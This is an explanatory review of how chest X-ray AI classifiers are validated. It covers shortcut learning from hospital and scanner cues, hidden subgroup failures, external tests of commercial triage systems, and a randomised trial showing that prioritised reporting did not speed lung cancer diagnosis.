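Internal validation tests a model on held-out data from the source of its training data, while external validation uses data from another source. Zech and colleagues published their comparison of the two a week before Dunnmon's paper appeared online. They trained networks to detect pneumonia, using 158,323 chest radiographs from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a hospital network in Indiana.

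| Source of training images | AUC on new images from the same source | AUC on images from outside |
|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | Mount Sinai 0.695 (significantly lower), Indiana 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | NIH 0.717 (significantly lower), Indiana 0.756 |
| NIH and Mount Sinai | 0.931 | Indiana 0.815 (significantly lower) |

Both comparisons without a significant drop used Indiana's images. Only 39 of those showed pneumonia, so the test could have missed a real difference.

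The 0.931 is odd because the same network scored only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on the NIH images alone. The combined score is higher because 34% of Mount Sinai's images showed pneumonia, against about 1% of the NIH's, so Mount Sinai supplied roughly 92% of the pneumonia images in the combined test set but only 20% of the others. A model that ignored the lungs and scored every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image would correctly rank 0.92 × 0.80, or 74%, of the pairs of one image with pneumonia and one without. It would tie on another 25%, giving an AUC of about 0.86. Zech and colleagues tried this rule and measured 0.861.

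A network can easily learn such a rule. Another CNN that Zech's team trained identified the source of more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. Metal markers in the corners helped, but most regions of an image were enough on their own to identify its source.

The team then varied the pneumonia rates while keeping the total number of cases the same. When Mount Sinai and the NIH both had a rate of 5%, the network's AUC was 0.739 on new images from those hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. When Mount Sinai's rate was 9.9% and the NIH's was 0.1%, the shortcut raised the AUC to 0.899 on the internal test but lowered it to 0.641 in Indiana.

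A test at a single hospital can't reveal this kind of problem, because the test images contain the same shortcut as the training images. Suppose a hospital takes half of its radiographs with portable machines, mostly of patients too ill to leave their beds. If 80% of the portable images and 40% of the others are abnormal, a network that recognises only the type of machine gets an AUC of 0.71. Expert relabelling, which Dunnmon's team used for its 533 test images, doesn't help, because the labels are correct and the portable images really are abnormal more often.

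Such shortcuts also exist within real hospitals. At Mount Sinai, a network distinguished portable images taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department with no errors in 6,254 images. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41% versus 33%). The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the emergency images were stored with black and white reversed, which the researchers noticed only when they looked through the images afterwards.

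This weakens the argument for training a separate network at each hospital. A local network avoids differences between hospitals but not between departments. It might perform well for years and then become less accurate when the hospital replaces a scanner.

Performance doesn't always drop much at an outside hospital. Tang and colleagues' normal/abnormal network still reached an AUC of 0.94 in Indiana. *External Validation of an Artificial Intelligence Triaging System for Chest X-Rays* (2025) reports a test of TRIA, a commercial Brazilian system for the same task. Its developers trained it on 275,399 radiographs, and the test used 1,045 from a São Paulo university hospital that had supplied none of the training images. The best version reached an AUC of 0.927, flagging 84.5% of the abnormal images and leaving 86.1% of the normal ones unflagged. The version closest to the commercial product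 flagged 92.2% of the abnormal images but left only 68.5% of the normal ones unflagged.

These figures probably overstate TRIA's performance somewhat. Its manufacturer paid for the study, and the researchers appear to have used the test images to choose the best version's cut-off. Nearly half of the test images were abnormal, whereas the manufacturer's surveys at new client sites found about one abnormal image for every five normal ones. At that ratio, about 55% of the images that the best version flags would be abnormal, compared with 84% in the test.

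Performance can also fall when researchers test a product on patients as they arrive instead of on stored images. The TRIA researchers list two earlier results for another product, Lunit INSIGHT, which had an AUC of 0.94 in a retrospective test and 0.84 in a prospective one. The drop of 0.10 is nearly as large as the difference in AUC between Dunnmon's networks trained on 20,000 and 2,000 images.

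The TRIA test was also limited because the researchers found abnormal images by searching reports for seven terms, including "pneumonia", "effusion" and "nodule". They could not have included a radiograph as abnormal if its only abnormality was a broken rib, so the AUC doesn't measure how well TRIA detects fractures.

### Subgroups that an average conceals

In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2020), Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues examined three sets of medical images for hidden stratification, meaning a model's weak performance on unlabelled subgroups.

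If every subgroup of abnormal images is compared with the same normal images, the overall AUC is a weighted average:

AUC = Σᵢ *s*ᵢ × AUCᵢ,

where *s*ᵢ is subgroup *i*'s share of the abnormal images. Suppose 2% of the abnormal images show an untreated collapsed lung, and a network has an AUC of 0.70 on these and 0.965 on the rest. Its overall AUC is 0.02 × 0.70 + 0.98 × 0.965, or about 0.960. If the network did no better than chance on the collapsed lungs, the overall figure would be 0.956. If it reached 0.95 on them, the overall figure would be 0.965. A test set like Dunnmon's would contain about five such images and have a standard error of about 0.009, so researchers could not tell these three networks apart.

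A broad class such as "abnormal" is especially vulnerable because it covers dozens of conditions, many of them rare. Training also usually minimises the average error, which a network can reduce more by improving slightly on a common condition than by learning to recognise a rare one.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried three ways of finding subgroups on which a model performs poorly. In schema completion, experts decide in advance which subgroups matter and label the test images accordingly, but they can miss subgroups they didn't think of. In error auditing, a radiologist looks for patterns in the model's mistakes, which takes less labelling but depends on what the radiologist notices. In clustering, software groups images that produce similar responses inside the network, and the researchers could then compare the groups' error rates. Clustering needs less expert time, but it works only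 if the network's responses separate the subgroups that matter.

| Task | Measure | Overall | A stronger subgroup | A weaker subgroup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hip fractures | Sensitivity | 98.1% | Moderately displaced: 100% | Subtle: 90.0% |
| Abnormal bone radiographs (MURA) | AUC | 0.91 | Metal implants: 0.98 | Degenerative joint disease: 0.76 |
| Collapsed lung (ChestX-ray14) | AUC | 0.87 | With a chest drain: 0.94 | Without a chest drain: 0.77 |

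The hip fracture network had an overall AUC of 0.994. In the subgroups where it performed worse, its sensitivities were significantly lower but its AUCs were not. Even reporting an AUC for each subgroup can therefore miss a difference that appears at the cut-off a hospital would use.

MURA's labels, like Dunnmon's, came from radiologists' routine work. These labels and the subtle appearance of degenerative joint disease are more likely causes of the low AUC than rarity, which can't explain it because the disease made up 43% of the abnormal images. Radiologists had marked only 60% of the images with degenerative disease as abnormal, compared with 92% of those with fractures. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues suggest that radiologists in routine practice often leave out findings they consider unimportant. They add that the failure probably does little harm here, because degenerative disease is seldom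 urgent.

The result for collapsed lungs is much more worrying. While reviewing the network's errors, a radiologist noticed that many of the missed cases had no chest drain, so the network performed worst on untreated patients, who are in the most danger. About 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test set had a drain, which would make the weighted average of the AUCs with and without a drain 0.91 instead of the reported overall 0.87. The three AUCs therefore probably come from slightly different sets of images.

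Clustering found the same division without drain labels. In a cluster with few errors, 84% of the collapsed lungs had a drain, compared with 17% in a cluster with many errors. But on MURA, the clusters barely separated the subgroups.

The team tested possible causes directly using everyday photographs. They removed 75% of the dolphin pictures from the training data of a network that classified images into marine mammals and other categories. Its accuracy on dolphins fell from 78% to 64%, while its accuracy on marine mammals as a whole fell only from 69% to 65%.

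In their 2020 paper, Oakden-Rayner and colleagues cite the *Radiology* study as an example of researchers checking subgroups, and report that its networks had "substantially lower performance on fracture than on other diseases". This fits the network's known weakness outside thoracic disease. Unreliable routine labels might be part of the reason, if radiologists sometimes marked old, healed fractures as normal.

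There is less evidence that the chest radiograph study led to the audit. Dunnmon and Ré worked on both, but the shorter preprint by Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) does not cite the *Radiology* paper, and the authors don't say in either version that the fracture result prompted their work.

### Finding subgroups without labels

Hospitals rarely have labels for every subgroup that might matter. *Addressing Hidden Stratification* (Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2020) proposed a way to reduce performance gaps when the subgroups are unknown. Dunnmon also helped develop Domino, a clustering method that *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* (Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) adapted for monitoring medical systems.

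Bissoto's team trained a network to detect enlarged hearts and divided 22,281 test radiographs into 15 groups, using the network's predictions and a description of each image from a separate, general-purpose model. Accuracy was around 90% in most groups but below 60% in some. Sorting the same images by recorded attributes, such as age, sex and other diseases, revealed no group with accuracy that low.

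The comparison may exaggerate the advantage of clustering. Because the method uses the network's own predictions, it can group images with uncertain predictions, where almost any network's accuracy will be low. The groups also didn't match patients' sex, age or ethnicity, so a hospital might learn that its system fails on some images without learning which patients are at risk.

In *Beyond Metadata*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to make the groups easier to interpret. Their system, CAPRA, estimates attributes such as age group from the image itself, after calibration on a small set of images whose true attributes are known. Developers can use these estimates to check for groups on which a network performs poorly and to train one that does better on them.

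On chest radiographs with and without fluid around the lungs, adding CAPRA improved accuracy in the worst-performing group for four of five existing training methods. For the fifth, which had worked best on its own, accuracy in the worst-performing group fell from 77.7% to 74.5%, and balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) fell from 89.5% to 81.0%.

Networks may perform poorly on some groups of radiographs because of the image more than the patient. Halimi, Themyr and Abreu (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis*, grouped radiographs by their balance of fine detail and broad shading, which can vary with the scanner and image processing. They trained networks on Stanford images and tested them on images from Stanford and three outside collections. AUCs varied more between these groups than between random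 groups of the same sizes, in some cases nearly twice as much. A hospital could use such groups to look for problems caused by its equipment even if it had no record of which machine took each image.

### Is normal or abnormal a useful question?

Dunnmon returned to the 2019 study in *Separating Hope from Hype*, a 2021 book chapter about the pitfalls of AI in radiology. Dunnmon warns there about reliance on internal validation, hidden subgroups, and AUCs, which don't show how a model performs at a particular cut-off. Dunnmon also notes that a triage system trained before a new disease such as COVID-19 appeared could wrongly move patients with that disease down the list. The Stanford images, taken between 1998 and 2012, contained no COVID-19 cases.

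Dunnmon nevertheless defends sorting radiographs into normal and abnormal, citing the 2019 study. Many researchers had trained networks to assign 14 diagnostic labels, some of which doctors use inconsistently. It isn't obvious how a high score on that task would help a radiologist. Triage has a clear place in a hospital's work, and researchers can directly measure whether urgent images get a faster report. A broad label can also catch images that a detector for a specific finding misses. In the São Paulo test, TRIA's opacity detector missed 38 images with an opacity, but the system still flagged 25 of them as abnormal.

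Dunnmon cites the study again to support limiting what a model has to do, for example by building a separate model for each institution. This is compatible with the warning about internal validation if each hospital tests its own model on the patients it will serve. But the differences between departments at Mount Sinai show that a model could still do well on such a test by using a shortcut.

Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, point out that "normal" has no agreed definition and may mean something different for a healthy young person than for an older patient with chronic lung disease. They consider systems that would report normal images without a radiologist, which UK law does not currently allow. With such a system, a radiologist might never see a missed abnormality, whereas triage would only delay the review.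 Developers can set the cut-off to give a sensitivity above 99%, but specificity in the studies that Nash and colleagues cite was then only 28% to 67%. Even at that setting, a rare subgroup could account for most of the missed cases.

A hospital can choose which findings to prioritize instead of using a single broad class. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* (2026) describes how researchers in Greater Manchester did this with a system that detects 124 findings. They compared how often each finding appeared in 1,282 patients with lung cancer and in 13,802 consecutive radiographs requested by general practitioners. Their best selection of findings had a sensitivity of 95.9% for lung cancer and an estimated specificity of 79.1%. The cancer patients all had visible abnormalities on their radiographs, so the sensitivity doesn't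 account for cancers that aren't visible on a radiograph.

Faster reports, the benefit that Dunnmon thought researchers could measure directly, may not lead to faster care. Woznitza, Smith and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway*, a randomised trial with 93,326 radiographs at five groups of English hospitals. Software analysed every image, but the hospitals used its results to reorder the reading list only on randomly chosen days.

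| Median time from radiograph | Without prioritisation | With prioritisation |
|---|---|---|
| To the radiograph report | 47.0 hours | 34.1 hours |
| To a CT scan | 53 days | 53 days |
| To a lung cancer diagnosis | 46 days | 44 days |

Only the time to the report changed significantly. In an article by NIHR UCLH BRC, the research centre that supported the trial, Woznitza said that "the bottleneck isn't the reporting; it's everything that happens next", such as arranging scans and clinic appointments. An earlier study by members of the same team supports this. When radiographers reported images immediately and sent patients for a CT scan the same day, the median time to a lung cancer diagnosis fell from 63 days to 32.

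The software might have been more useful as a second reader. Of the 558 patients diagnosed with lung cancer, 53 had a radiograph that the software marked abnormal but the original report described as normal. They waited a median of 106 days for their diagnosis, compared with 38 days for patients whose radiograph was abnormal according to both. However, acting on such disagreements would take a lot of work, because the software and the report differed on 30% of all radiographs. Experts reviewed 26,505 of these cases and found nothing that needed action in 81% of them.

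The trial is strong evidence against using triage alone to speed up lung cancer diagnosis in this setting, but it provides little information about emergencies in which a few hours matter. General practitioners had requested all the radiographs, and the experts found a collapsed lung in only 14 of the images they reviewed.
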